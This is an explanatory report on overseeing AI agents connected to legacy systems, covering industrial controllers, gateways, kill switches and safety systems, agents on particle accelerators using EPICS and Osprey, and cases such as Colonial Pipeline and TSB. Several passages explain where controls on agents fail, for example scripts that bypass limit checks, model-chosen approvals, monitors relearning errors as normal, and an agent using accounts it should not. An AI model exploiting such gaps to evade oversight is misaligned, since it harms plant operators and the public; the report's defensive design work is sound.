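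Logs on old devices are often minimal. The Modbus specification, for example, gives devices on serial lines a counter of successful messages. An investigator could use it to learn that a PLC had carried out 4,112 requests, but not what they were. CISA advises collecting evidence from other sources, including engineering files, database queries, network traffic and readings from the industrial process.

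The monitoring software that companies install on office computers rarely works on controllers and other equipment below the level of the operators' screens. Old controllers have too little computing power, and manufacturers often prevent owners from adding software or restrict it in the warranty. Many monitoring products also need a connection to the vendor's servers, which an isolated plant may prohibit. Even an ordinary network scan can knock an old device offline, so an agent exploring the network could stop a piece of equipment without sending it a command.

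CISA recommends just-in-time access only where it does not compromise safety, and tells owners to make sure they still grant access promptly. If access is slow, staff may set up unofficial workarounds. Operators already use timed access to limit suppliers' remote connections to maintenance windows. That arrangement would suit an agent with a scheduled job, but not one that responds to faults, which can happen at any time.

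The guide also requires emergency access. Plants keep "break-glass" accounts, which let staff bypass the normal restrictions in a crisis, and the guide recommends making them short-lived and auditing them strictly. An agent could use such an account to bypass every other control, so the plant has to store the password where the agent can't read it.

### Controls around the controller

When a device can't support these controls, its owner puts compensating controls on the network around it. Each of the common ones meets some of the needs of an agent's operator.

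A jump host is a hardened computer in the buffer network that serves as the only entrance for remote access. Users log in there under their own names, with a second proof of identity, before they can reach anything in the plant. CISA strongly recommends a jump host for adding user authentication to old networks, and some products also record sessions and limit their length. An agent that connects this way can have its own identity and time-limited access. However, the PLC still receives anonymous requests from the jump host, and screen recordings are hard for a program to check. If the second proof is a code on a staff member's phone, a person has to approve each of the agent's sessions, which the plant may want.

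A pair of gateways can protect Modbus requests by sending them through an encrypted tunnel. The first gateway encrypts each request, and the second, near the PLC, decrypts it. The second gateway can verify which machine sent the request and that nobody altered it in the tunnel, and refuse any request that fails either check. The PLC could not identify the agent's machine on its own. The cable from the second gateway to the PLC remains unprotected, as does any other route to the PLC. The tunnel also does not check whether a setpoint is correct, so a wrong one can still reach the PLC.

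To catch the wrong setpoint, the gateway has to read the request as well as protect it. The guide's finer controls include separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. A gateway with a map of the registers could similarly let the agent write only to the setpoint register, and only values from 50 to 350. Each write through the gateway would then be a monitored tool call that the gateway can block.

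Passive monitoring copies network traffic to a separate computer, which can't disturb an old device because it sends nothing back. That computer can learn the normal traffic pattern and flag departures from it, or compare the traffic with a written specification of valid behaviour. Both methods suit plants because their traffic changes little from day to day. Monitoring provides the log that the PLC can't keep, but it can only raise an alarm after the PLC has received the setpoint. If the agent and operators share a computer, the monitor can't reliably tell their messages apart, although an unusual burst of messages would be a clue. Introducing an agent also changes the normal pattern. If the monitor relearns that pattern while the agent is making mistakes, it may accept the mistakes as normal.

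A one-way data link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data out of the plant and nothing back in. In a common design, one side has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver. An agent on the office side can read every level and temperature but cannot send a command over the link. This is a much stronger form of read-only access than the Treasury's database permission, which a clerk could get wrong on a form. The agent can still give bad advice that a person follows. The diode also covers only its own path, so a supplier's remote connection or a USB stick could still carry a change into the plant.

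A plant that only wants an agent to analyse readings should therefore use a one-way link, which makes most of the other controls on the agent's commands unnecessary. If the agent has to change something, the register-checking gateway is the most useful of these safeguards, provided the plant closes the other routes to the PLC.

### Why secure protocols go unused

Owners could in principle replace the anonymous messages with Modbus Security. The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* describes how it encrypts the traditional messages and uses digital certificates to authenticate both ends. If an agent's computer had its own certificate, even the PLC could distinguish it from the operators' computers.

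MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes CISA as saying that secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for over two decades. CISA interviewed owners and operators in five sectors, including water, energy and chemicals, to find out why so few plants use these versions. It published the results on 10 February 2026 as *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*.

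Cost was a primary barrier to adopting secure industrial protocols, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Operators told CISA that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the original component, sometimes plus licence fees. They found it easier to justify spending on network separation and monitoring because they could predict the cost.

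Certificates also have to be renewed, which plants are not organised to do. Operators worried that a device might drop a critical safety message because its certificate had expired. Operators maintain the devices but security teams manage the certificates, so renewals can be missed. ASD's ACSC (2025) tells buyers to look for products whose certificates "fail loudly", so that somebody notices the expiry.

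Some of the resistance arose because many operators mistakenly assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make monitoring and troubleshooting harder. Signing a message proves who sent it and that nobody has changed it, without hiding the contents as encryption does. CISA recommends signing messages broadly and encrypting only where necessary, for example to protect passwords. For controlling agents, signing is more useful than encryption because it identifies the sender and leaves the setpoint readable to a monitor.

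Checking signatures can delay some messages too much. One standard for electricity systems requires certain protection messages to arrive within 3 milliseconds, and an old processor may need longer than that to check a signature. But an agent's setpoint change can usually tolerate a one-second delay. A plant could start by signing those commands and leave the fastest messages unsigned.

Signing will still be impossible on some equipment. In Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026), Richard Groome of e2e-assure cites hardware limits, suppliers' restrictions and the terms of safety certificates. He recommends security monitoring instead, which his company sells, but the obstacles he lists are consistent with the guide's account of old devices.

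### Stopping a process that is already running

Suppose the agent means to set the tank level to 300 centimetres but wrongly assumes the register is in millimetres and writes 3,000. The level is at 300 centimetres and rising by 2 centimetres a minute, so the tank will overflow in 50 minutes. A member of staff notices within a minute and has several things to switch off.

| Action | What happens to the tank |
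|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The setpoint stays at 3,000 and the tank overflows |
| Cut the agent's access | The same |
| Restore the old setpoint | The PLC stops the pump in its next cycle |
| Stop the PLC | The pump stops if its output switches off when the PLC halts, and so may everything else the PLC runs |
| Press the pump's emergency stop | The pump loses power, whatever the PLC's program does |
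| Do nothing | A separate high-level switch, if there is one, cuts the pump's power at 380 centimetres, after 40 minutes |

In agent guidance, "kill switch" usually refers to the first two actions, but neither affects the water here. Restoring the setpoint is the best response, but staff need to know the old value and have a way to send it. If they cut off a gateway that they also use, they may have to walk to the pump to change the setpoint.

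Emergency stops and safety instrumented systems do not depend on the PLC. An emergency stop is usually a button on a hard-wired circuit that removes power from a machine. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and automatically brings the equipment to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. The high-level switch is similar but simpler. It works the same way whether an agent, an operator or a broken sensor on the PLC caused the high level.

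These systems cover only the dangers that engineers anticipated. A setpoint of 340 would waste electricity for months without tripping anything. The safe state also depends on the equipment. Switching off the tank's pump is safe, but switching off a pump that cools a reactor may be dangerous, so a general-purpose kill switch that cuts the power could cause an accident.

The safety system also has to be inaccessible to the agent. If an agent can change both the setpoint and the trip limit, one misunderstanding about units could lead it to set both wrong. CISA recommends separating safety systems from ordinary control systems so that intruders can't compromise them. In 2017, human attackers used Trisis, which CISA lists among malware tailored to OT, against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

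Disconnecting a whole network is risky. CISA warns that aggressive isolation can disrupt critical processes and lead to safety incidents. For example, a pumping station might take its level reading from a reservoir ten miles away. When staff cut the network, the station's PLC may keep using the last reading it received. If that reading was "half full", the pump keeps running indefinitely.

The guide recommends designing each part of the plant to run without the others, and deciding in advance where staff may disconnect systems and who has the authority to do it. The right response depends on what has gone wrong. If intruders have reached the safety network, the owner may do best to shut the plant down and accept the financial loss, but the plant may be able to keep running if they have reached only a standalone engineering computer.

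### Colonial Pipeline

The shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 gives an idea of how disruptive a very broad stop can be. The pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Criminals, not AI agents, had encrypted computers on the company's business network and demanded a ransom. An employee found the ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, later told the Senate that it had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6.10 a.m. The company wanted to keep the attack from spreading to the control systems.

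Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had reached Colonial Pipeline's control systems. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and began restarting the pipeline on 12 May, but deliveries took several more days to return to normal. Filling stations across the Southeast ran out of petrol, partly because drivers rushed to fill up.

Colonial's decision to shut down its pipeline was reasonable given what it knew that morning. It could not quickly tell how far the attackers had got, so it had no basis for choosing a more limited shutdown. Restarting was also harder than it might have been. In 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, partly because Colonial had not planned properly for a manual shutdown and restart.

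A plant with a misbehaving agent in its office network could face the same choice. If staff have an up-to-date list of the connections and accounts the agent can use, along with the related logs, they can shut off that access and keep the pumps running. Without the list, they may have to treat every system as suspect, as Colonial did.

### Falling back to ordinary automation

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC limits what AI should decide and also calls for failsafe mechanisms that return any process run with AI to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should set thresholds for switching, such as a minimum level of performance, and add the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing safety and incident procedures.

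On the tank, this could be a few lines in the PLC's program. The PLC would use the agent's setpoint only if it is between 50 and 350 and less than ten minutes old, and would otherwise return to a fixed 300. This is essentially a watchdog timer for the agent. Stopping the agent would then end its influence on the pump within ten minutes, which none of the switches on the agent itself could do. The fallback works only if 300 is still a sensible level and the old control program still runs properly, so the plant has to maintain and test a program it hardly ever uses.

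CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and they suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. They also advise owners to secure contract terms that give them control over turning a supplier's AI features on and off. Without such terms, an owner could be unable to turn off a feature in an emergency without the supplier's help.

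According to the guidance, owners should log the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from that of any ordinary user or machine. A PLC that uses basic Modbus can't do this because the request has no field for an identity, so the gateway has to write the log entry before it forwards the request. A passive monitor can keep a second record of network traffic, which an investigator can match to the gateway's by time. If a setpoint write appears only in the monitor's record, it must have bypassed the gateway.

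### Agents that write the controller's program

All these safeguards assume that an agent sends commands to a running plant, but an agent could instead write the program that the PLC runs. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building whole control systems this way. An engineer describes the task in words or drawings, and an agent writes the control program, installs it, monitors it and rewrites it when requirements change. The paper describes putting AI in direct, real-time control as "fraught with risk". In its design, the AI writes a conventional program that drives the equipment predictably.

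The paper includes a small demonstration of sorting products from a simulated conveyor belt. Three coloured lights stood in for the motor, a sensor and a robot arm, and the program ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. The agent, which used the language model DeepSeek V4, wrote and installed a program for a single type of product, then modified it so that a camera could distinguish several types. Liu and colleagues report that every stage finished without human help after the initial instruction.

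The demonstration shows that an agent can take a simple control program from description to operation. It provides little evidence about safety in a plant, since a mistake would only have lit the wrong light. Predictable operation does not ensure safety either, because a program that confuses centimetres with millimetres will overfill the tank every time. The authors acknowledge that ensuring the correctness and timing of AI-written programs is a major unsolved problem, and suggest mathematical verification as a promising approach.

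Even so, checking a program before installation is easier than supervising an agent during operation. An agent that adjusts the tank's setpoint every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and each takes effect within milliseconds of reaching the PLC. If the agent instead writes a rule for adjusting the setpoint, it needs no connection to the plant, and staff have one document to check. They can spend a week reviewing it and test it against a year of recorded water levels.

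Plants already have a procedure for reviewing changes, called management of change. As CISA describes it, engineers, safety staff, operators and maintenance staff each review a proposed change before a manager authorises it, and the plant makes a full backup immediately before and after the change. Reviewers can then go back to the earlier version if the new program is faulty, although some old devices allow only partial backups or none.

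Review also has weaknesses. A reviewer has to imagine every situation that might arise while the program runs, including a sensor failure that happens once in ten years, whereas a supervisor of a live agent has to judge what it is doing now. Knight's obsolete trading code did no harm for years before somebody activated it. An agent can also write programs much faster than a review board can read them. If the plant approves one change a month and the agent proposes one a day, managers will be tempted to skim the proposals.

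The advantage disappears if the agent can install its own programs. In the demonstration, the researchers instructed the agent to deploy and run the program as soon as it had written it. In the full proposal, the agent also keeps revising programs as requirements change, so a review of the first version would be of little use in judging the one running six months later.

Many PLCs have a physical key switch that blocks program changes while it is in the "run" position, and even quite old equipment may have one. The agent can deliver its program as a file for an engineer to test on a spare controller. After approval, the engineer turns the key, installs the program, compares the installed version with the approved file, and turns the key back. The last step is easy to forget. At the Saudi plant in 2017, staff had left the key on the safety controllers in the programming position.

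## Language-model agents at particle accelerators

Two American laboratories have gone further than the conveyor-belt demonstration and let AI agents change settings on working particle accelerators. An accelerator uses electric fields and magnets to speed up and steer a beam of particles. In both laboratories' accelerators, electrons circle a ring and give off X-rays, which researchers use at experimental stations called beamlines. The agents access the equipment through control software that programmers began writing in 1988.

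### EPICS and its named values

That software is the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System (EPICS), which began at Los Alamos National Laboratory. More than 50 large science institutions now use it. Its developers still release new versions, so despite its age it is not necessarily a legacy system, though some of the hardware attached to it may be legacy.

Devices connect to an input/output controller, a computer that keeps a record of each quantity it measures or sets. The controller makes those records available on the network as named values called process variables. The *Architecture Overview* for Osprey, Berkeley Lab's agent software, gives the example of SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT, the current in a magnet that corrects the beam's horizontal position. To put 1.7 amperes through the magnet, a program writes 1.7 to that variable, and the controller adjusts the power supply. A checkpoint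 can interpret such a request much more easily than a write to a numbered Modbus register.

EPICS also has access rules. *IOC Access Security* explains that a rule can depend on who is asking, which computer they are using, which value they want to change and what state the machine is in. In the manual's example, control-room operators may change most everyday settings at any time, but engineers may do so only while the accelerator is out of operation. Supervisors may change everything, but only after somebody sets a permit value to 1. The controller applies the rules itself, so this protection is built in. A laboratory could use a similar permit to give an agent something close to just-in-time access. The example has no timer, however, so the permission lasts until somebody sets the value back.

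The controller does not verify the user's name it receives from the client program, so a malicious program could supply an operator's name. An agent running in an operator's account gets the operator's permissions without forging a name. The rules are also optional. EPICS was not designed to stop a "sophisticated saboteur" and relies on laboratories to restrict physical and network access.

*Cyber Secure Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System* (McIntyre, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes Secure PVAccess, a remedy that encrypts the traffic and uses certificates to verify who is at each end. SLAC, another laboratory in California, has begun using it to connect outside computing services to the gateways of working accelerators. *Secure integration of SLAC S3DF with EPICS control systems* (Williams and Zhou, 2025) reports that each client gets a short-lived certificate. SLAC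 built this for scientific computing, but an agent could get an expiring identity in the same way. Older sites would need some work first, because the newer protocol is not quite a drop-in replacement for the original, according to EPICS.

### Agents in use

Berkeley Lab's agent, the Accelerator Assistant, works on the Advanced Light Source, which has more than 230,000 process variables and over 40 beamlines. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the light source's insertion devices, magnets with an adjustable gap that make the electrons emit X-rays. A user asked the agent to look up the range of gaps over the previous three days, move each device through that range and back, and measure the beam's height at 30 points during the movement. The agent found the right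 process variables, wrote the scripts, ran the scan and plotted the results. The beam size stayed stable, as the physicists expected.

The agent prepared the experiment in a few minutes, while an expert would typically need several hours. Berkeley Lab's *AI for smarter more powerful more efficient particle accelerators* (2026) describes this as setting up the experiment 100 times faster. That figure comes from one task, relies on an estimate of the manual time, and excludes the measurement, which takes about an hour either way. If the agent cut preparation from five hours to three minutes, the whole job would fall from six hours to 63 minutes, or about six times faster.

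The laboratory requires an operator to approve all write access. The agent runs on a framework called Osprey, which produces a complete plan before it calls any tool. Operators can edit or reject individual steps before anything moves (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, *Osprey*, 2025). A single approval can cover many changes, though. A script that moves a device through 30 points and back makes about 60, so the operator has to read it carefully.

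At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, agents on the Advanced Photon Source accelerator also use Osprey, mostly to read data. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes several of their jobs. One agent went through two years of records from the sensors that track the beam's position, separated brief glitches from real faults, and identified the worst units for repair. Another looked for the source of a 60-hertz wobble in the beam and found a power supply that behaved differently from similar units. Staff have now scheduled it for inspection.

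Argonne's accelerator agents may write only to channels on an approved list, within limits for each channel. They currently change settings only during well-defined measurements, such as measuring beam quality in the injector, which feeds electrons into the ring. The agent chooses the configuration and starts an existing measurement routine rather than writing its own.

A separate agent works at one of Argonne's beamlines, an X-ray microscope called the hard X-ray nanoprobe. In one session, a user asked for a detailed scan around the centre of a boundary in the sample. The agent found the boundary in earlier images, calculated the coordinates and started the scan with a single tool call.

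Neither Hellert and colleagues nor Du and colleagues report how often an agent requested a wrong setting or how often a check refused one. Their cases are good evidence that agents can do useful work under these controls, but they provide little evidence of how well the controls catch mistakes.

Other parts of the programme are still plans. Du and colleagues designed their system around a central hub, not yet built, through which agents would find and use a facility's tools. They report that Osprey now runs at several accelerators. In Reichel's article on a January 2026 workshop, a Berkeley Lab scientist says the goal is to reach control rooms at seven national laboratories.

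One of the seven is Fermilab, whose control system is a harder case. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) calls it a legacy system. It manages over 500,000 devices, settings and readings, and programs can reach 30,000 of them only through hardware that the laboratory set up more than 50 years ago. Most of its automation is fixed scripts, simple control loops or people changing settings remotely. The paper recommends language models for finding information, writing code and routine analysis.

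### One magnet change, step by step

Du and colleagues advise laboratories to treat an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". An instruction in the agent's prompt therefore does not count as a safeguard, because the model may misread it. Osprey already implements much of the design they recommend. Suppose an operator asks for another half an ampere in the corrector magnet, which is now at 1.2:

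1. The agent looks up the magnet's name, reads the current and makes a tool call asking for 1.7. A separate tool server connects to the control system. Du and colleagues recommend that the server also keep any credentials, so that the agent can't use them elsewhere.
2. Osprey checks a master switch for writes, which is off until staff turn it on. The documentation calls this a kill switch, but it only blocks new changes. The agent keeps running and the magnet keeps its last setting.
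3. Osprey compares 1.7 with the magnet's minimum, maximum and largest permitted step. If the agent had misplaced the decimal point and asked for 17, Osprey would refuse and nothing would reach the magnet. According to Osprey's *Add a Connector*, staff can also block writes to any channel that is not on the list.
4. The operator sees the proposed value and the magnet's name, and approves or rejects the change.
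5. The tool server writes 1.7 and can read the value back to confirm it.

The accelerator's existing machine protection stays active while the agent runs, and an operator can override the agent at any time. Like a plant's safety instrumented system, machine protection should not depend on the agent's software.

A wrong value within the limits still passes, as it would at the waterworks. A rapid series of small steps that adds up to a large one passes too, unless the laboratory also limits the rate of commands, as Du and colleagues recommend.

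Scripts can also change the magnet's settings, but Osprey doesn't run the check in step 3 before a script as it does before a direct write. The component that connects Osprey to EPICS can check limits for scripts that use it, but a script that opened its own EPICS connection would avoid both checks. Du and colleagues tell developers not to write such scripts. Their stronger recommendation is to put an EPICS gateway between the agent's computer and the control system, and to make it read-only except for the values a job needs to change. The gateway applies to every script on that computer, provided the computer has no other route to the control system, as complete mediation requires.

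A laboratory can also weaken the approval step. Osprey can be set to ask for approval every time, never, or only when the model decides to ask. The last setting conflicts with the six cyber security agencies' advice that an agent should not choose which of its actions need approval. BAIT MCP, an Argonne tool server for beamlines, has no approval step because its design leaves approval to the harness. If a laboratory connects it to a harness that doesn't ask for approval either, the agent can move equipment without review.

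### Two programs and one magnet

Two programs can interfere with each other even when all of these checks work correctly. For example, an automatic correction script might be about to lower the same magnet's current by 0.3 amperes while the agent is waiting for approval to raise it by 0.5.

| Time | What happens | Current afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The agent reads the current and asks to write 1.7 | 1.2 |
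| 10 seconds | The script reads 1.2 and writes 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 40 seconds | The operator approves, and the tool server writes 1.7 | 1.7 |

The two changes together should have produced 1.4. Instead, the agent's write erased the script's correction, and the current jumped by 0.8 when the operator had meant to approve a rise of 0.5. Both values were within the limits. Human approval made the clash more likely because it left 40 seconds between the agent's reading and its write.

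A lock prevents this by letting only one program at a time change the magnet. The agent takes the lock before it reads the current, and the script has to wait until the agent releases it. The agent's harness is the easiest place to put the lock, because the laboratory has to set up the harness anyway, but a lock there doesn't stop the script. The script writes straight to the controller, which has no record of the lock and accepts the change.

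| Where the lock is | What it restrains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's harness | Parallel calls by that agent | Other agents, scripts and operators' screens |
| A shared queue | Everyone who sends work through the queue | Programs and people that write to EPICS directly |
| The equipment's controller | Every program that writes over the network | Links inside the controller and hand controls on the equipment |

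Many of Argonne's beamlines can use the second arrangement. The Bluesky Queue Server, a program that carries out one operation at a time, refuses an agent's write while a scan is running but still lets the agent read values. Du and colleagues point out that the server cannot detect a manual EPICS command or an operator nudging a motor. They recommend putting the lock as close to the equipment as possible, at a point where commands from agents, people and scripts all pass through. For the magnet, that point is the controller, because every network request ends up there.

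EPICS's access rules could probably supply such a lock. A value in the controller could be set to 1 when the agent controls the magnet and 2 when the script does. The rules would then let each write only when its own number is set. A single program would have to assign the lock, or the agent and the script could both try to take it at once. The lock would also depend on the user names in the rules being trustworthy.

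A lock has to expire in case its holder crashes. If it lasts 60 seconds and the model takes 90 seconds to respond, the script may hold the lock by then. A controller that checks the lock's holder at every write will refuse the agent's late request. If only the harness tracks the lock, it may still send the request because it took the lock earlier. Du and colleagues also want operators to be able to revoke a lock, so that an agent can't keep a person from the controls.

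The Advanced Photon Source's accelerator does not have a full lock of this kind. Some process variables mark equipment that an automated process is changing and stop another such process from starting, but Osprey does not yet arbitrate between agents that try to use the same equipment. Du and colleagues say this has not limited them in practice while write access is so restricted, but they expect to need arbitration as agents become more common and more autonomous.

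### What a water utility or bank would lack

Berkeley Lab requires approval for every write its accelerator agents make, and Argonne keeps its agents mostly read-only, even though accelerators are unusually well suited to trying out agents.

One advantage of accelerators is their expert staff. The physicists at the Advanced Light Source already expected the beam size to stay constant, so a faulty scan would probably have stood out. A small water utility may have one operator on duty and nobody who can review a script. A large bank has qualified reviewers, but they would soon be unable to keep up with an agent that handles thousands of customers' requests a day.

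A laboratory also owns the accelerator and runs its control system, so it can add a gateway or put a lock in a controller. A large bank can do the same on its own mainframe, but a small bank that rents its core system usually cannot. A water utility may own its controllers but need the supplier's consent to change them.

Independent machine protection is the accelerator safeguard that a bank most clearly lacks. An accelerator can shut off its beam when a reading becomes dangerous, whatever the agent intended. A waterworks may have a similar safeguard, such as a high-level switch on a tank. A bank has no sensor that trips when it pays the wrong person, and a cap on payments is only a partial substitute.

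Mistakes on an accelerator can still damage hardware or interrupt the beam. An interruption at the Advanced Light Source typically means losing at least 30 minutes of beam time, and sometimes several hours. But the laboratory can switch off the beam without interrupting an essential public service, and it can install and test a lock during scheduled maintenance. A water utility has to keep supplying water during such work, and a bank that offers instant payments has to make them at any hour.

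Few people have a financial motive to tamper with a corrector magnet, so unverified user names may be tolerable on a restricted laboratory network. A bank has to assume that somebody will forge a user name.

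## Replacing old systems instead of adding controls

An organisation could avoid many of these workarounds by replacing the old system before connecting agents. A new system can recognise each agent, give it narrow permissions and record what it does. This works only if somebody builds these controls into the new system and the owner finishes the replacement in a reasonable time, which governments have often failed to do.

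### Old systems in the US and British governments

GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) is the latest American review of critical old systems. The audit office asked 24 federal agencies which three systems they most needed to modernise, and they named 69 in all. It scored these on 16 attributes, such as age, supplier support and security risk, and selected the 11 with the highest scores. These were 23 to 60 years old, and six were over 40. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security weaknesses.

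GAO expects a modernisation plan to contain milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what happens to the old system. Three of the 11 systems had a plan with all three elements, six had an incomplete plan and two had no plan. Work had reportedly begun on seven of the eight systems without a complete plan. Agencies gave completion dates for only five systems, ranging from September 2026 to 2031.

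Such dates often slip. GAO had drawn up a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had finished three. Among the rest, the health department expected to need another decade and Homeland Security had no completion date, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems*. *VA’s benefits system overhaul is running into some familiar problems* (Graham, August 2026) reported that auditors had found gaps in the planning, cost estimates and oversight of a new benefits system for veterans, which could delay it further.

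Costs are just as hard to predict. The US tax agency runs a file of business taxpayers' accounts that dates from 1965 and costs $332 million a year. In 2024 the agency estimated that modernising it would cost $549 million, while an independent assessment put it at $1.25 billion, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. Even the higher figure is less than four years of running costs, so the agency could justify the expense if the new system were much cheaper to run. But federal agencies already spend about 80% of their combined IT budget of more than $100 billion on operating and maintaining existing systems, which leaves relatively little for new ones.

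GAO has asked Congress to make agencies write plans for their most critical systems. A bill introduced in April 2026 would require a full inventory and five-year plans, according to *Modernizing federal enterprise*, an article by CGI, which sells modernisation work.

The British government had 228 legacy systems in March 2024, 28% of them with the highest risk rating, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes*, which cites the National Audit Office. This count isn't comparable with GAO's 69, because GAO asked each agency for only three systems. City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems* cites a government review that found half of central government's IT spending went on maintaining legacy systems.

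The British government doesn't have a complete list of its legacy IT systems. Its 2024 survey left out the Ministry of Defence, and some of the organisations surveyed didn't reply, according to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The survey scored systems on seven criteria similar to those in the government's current definition of legacy IT. None covers whether a system can distinguish between callers or stop a running job, so even a complete list would not show which systems most need new controls before an agent uses them. In October 2026 the government promised an action plan by the end of the year for setting up a modernisation taskforce, according to the UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

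### TSB's move in April 2018

A completed replacement can also go badly. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved 5.2 million customers to a new core platform over one weekend, and service did not return to normal until 10 December. The move did not involve AI agents, so it is evidence only about replacing a bank's core system.

TSB's old platform was working well. The bank had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still rented Lloyds' systems, and its contract allowed this until 2024. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British firms treat customers, outside advisers recommended in December 2014 that TSB leave Lloyds' systems by copying the platform. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a British version of its own platform, Proteo, a move it expected to save about £160 million a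 year. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, built the new version with the help of 85 other suppliers.

The planners worked backwards from a target of the end of 2017 instead of working out how long each job would take. When the project fell behind, TSB drew up a second plan in much the same way and announced a new date before finishing the plan. Tests meant to run one after another ran at the same time, and the last ended the day before the board met to decide.

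The most serious gap was in the load tests, which check whether a system copes with large numbers of users. The platform ran in two data centres at once, so that either could keep the bank going if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together but agreed to SABIS's proposal to test only one. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, TSB made this decision informally, without documenting it or referring it to senior committees. TSB's IT staff had considered the risk that testing both centres would disrupt services already running there, but not the risk of leaving the test out.

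The two data centres were supposed to be identical, but they differed in some respects. The FCA thinks the missing test would probably have revealed the fault behind much of the disruption to online banking. The PRA more cautiously calls the omission a lost opportunity to find some of the errors.

TSB's board defended its decision to go ahead in its reply to an independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May, citing nine successful rehearsals and earlier stages of the move, and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees (TSB, 2019). But 1,600 is only about 0.03% of the number of customers TSB had, so the board could learn very little from the pilot about how the platform would behave under a full load. The reviewers also found the live trials too small, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*.

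Online banking opened by 6 p.m. on Sunday 22 April. TSB took it down at 7 p.m. because customers reported seeing other people's finances. On Monday only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded, and 59% of payments attempted there failed. Customers telephoned or went to their branches instead, but all 550 branches also had problems. TSB could not go back to the Lloyds platform, so it had to repair the new one while customers were using it.

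The bank received 225,492 complaints in the following year and paid £32.7 million in redress. TSB (2019) put the total cost of the aftermath in 2018 at £330.2 million, including £49.1 million in fraud and operational losses, and expected to recover £153 million from SABIS. About 80,000 customers switched to another bank that year, up from 50,000 the year before. The regulators fined TSB a combined £48.65 million, after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA also fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2023).

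One case can't show how often such moves fail, since regulators don't write long reports about successful ones. Once TSB's new platform worked, staff could open a current account in half the time. Much of the damage came from moving nearly everyone at once with no way to switch back. IBM's report on the failure described a bank that opened its new platform first to staff, then to selected groups of customers, and only later to everyone.

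### Permissions that changed in the move

TSB's board said that every customer's account had moved correctly "to the penny", but some permissions had not. These permission errors affected far fewer people than the failed logins did, but they are the TSB errors most directly relevant to agents.

Some customers were linked to another person's account, for instance through a power of attorney, and could normally see that account only in a branch. After the move, 440 customers could see the linked data online. Another 138 people, whose employers had given them access to some of a business's accounts, could reach all of them through internet banking. An agent working for one of those employees would have had the same access, and might well have used an account it was not supposed to use.

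Money is easier to check than permissions. A bank can add up the balances on the old system and the new one, and the totals should match. Permissions have no such total, so staff have to log in as different kinds of user and try things the system should refuse, which is also how an agent's read-only login needs to be tested. A bank with millions of customers can only test a sample.

### What AI has changed

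The British environment department, Defra, has used AI to shorten the programming involved in replacing old applications. Defra's *What is LAP?* describes a two-stage method. AI first reads the old application's source code and other materials and writes a document describing what the application has to do. An automated loop then builds a replacement from that document. Defra's *Lessons Learned* advises teams to convert PowerPoint slides into images, because the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had trouble interpreting the slides.

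The science and technology department, which ran the first trial with Defra, told Parliament that the tools completed "9 months of work in just 4 weeks", according to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Defra's teams then continued without the science department's help, and four more public bodies have begun trials. The speed-up is the government's own figure and comes without an error rate, the programming language or an explanation of how anyone checked the results, so it is weak evidence of how well AI would translate a bank's COBOL. MPs have also become wary of such figures. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) lists hype as one of four barriers to digital government, and gives a "supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving" as an example.

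Even if the figure is right, a whole replacement would not be ten times faster. Suppose a replacement takes 36 months, with 12 for writing code and 24 for agreeing requirements, testing and moving the data. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the coding takes just over a month and the project still takes about 25 months. AI can help with the other stages too, but a load test on two data centres still requires the use of both, and a committee still has to decide whether to go ahead.

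AI may be more useful for explaining old code than for translating it. A readable description of each program would help whoever has to maintain or replace it, as well as someone who is only building a gateway and needs to know what a numeric transaction code does. An explanation can be wrong, but it does not run as a faulty translation would, and a programmer can check it against the code before relying on it.

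### Why translated code may keep the old rules

Translating an old program into a new language does not add any controls by itself. Suppose a COBOL program issues a refund whenever the request comes from the user ID REFUND1, a service account that four other programs share. AI translates the program into Java, and the Java version follows the same rule. If the bank connects an agent through that account, the new program still can't distinguish the agent's requests from those of the other four programs.

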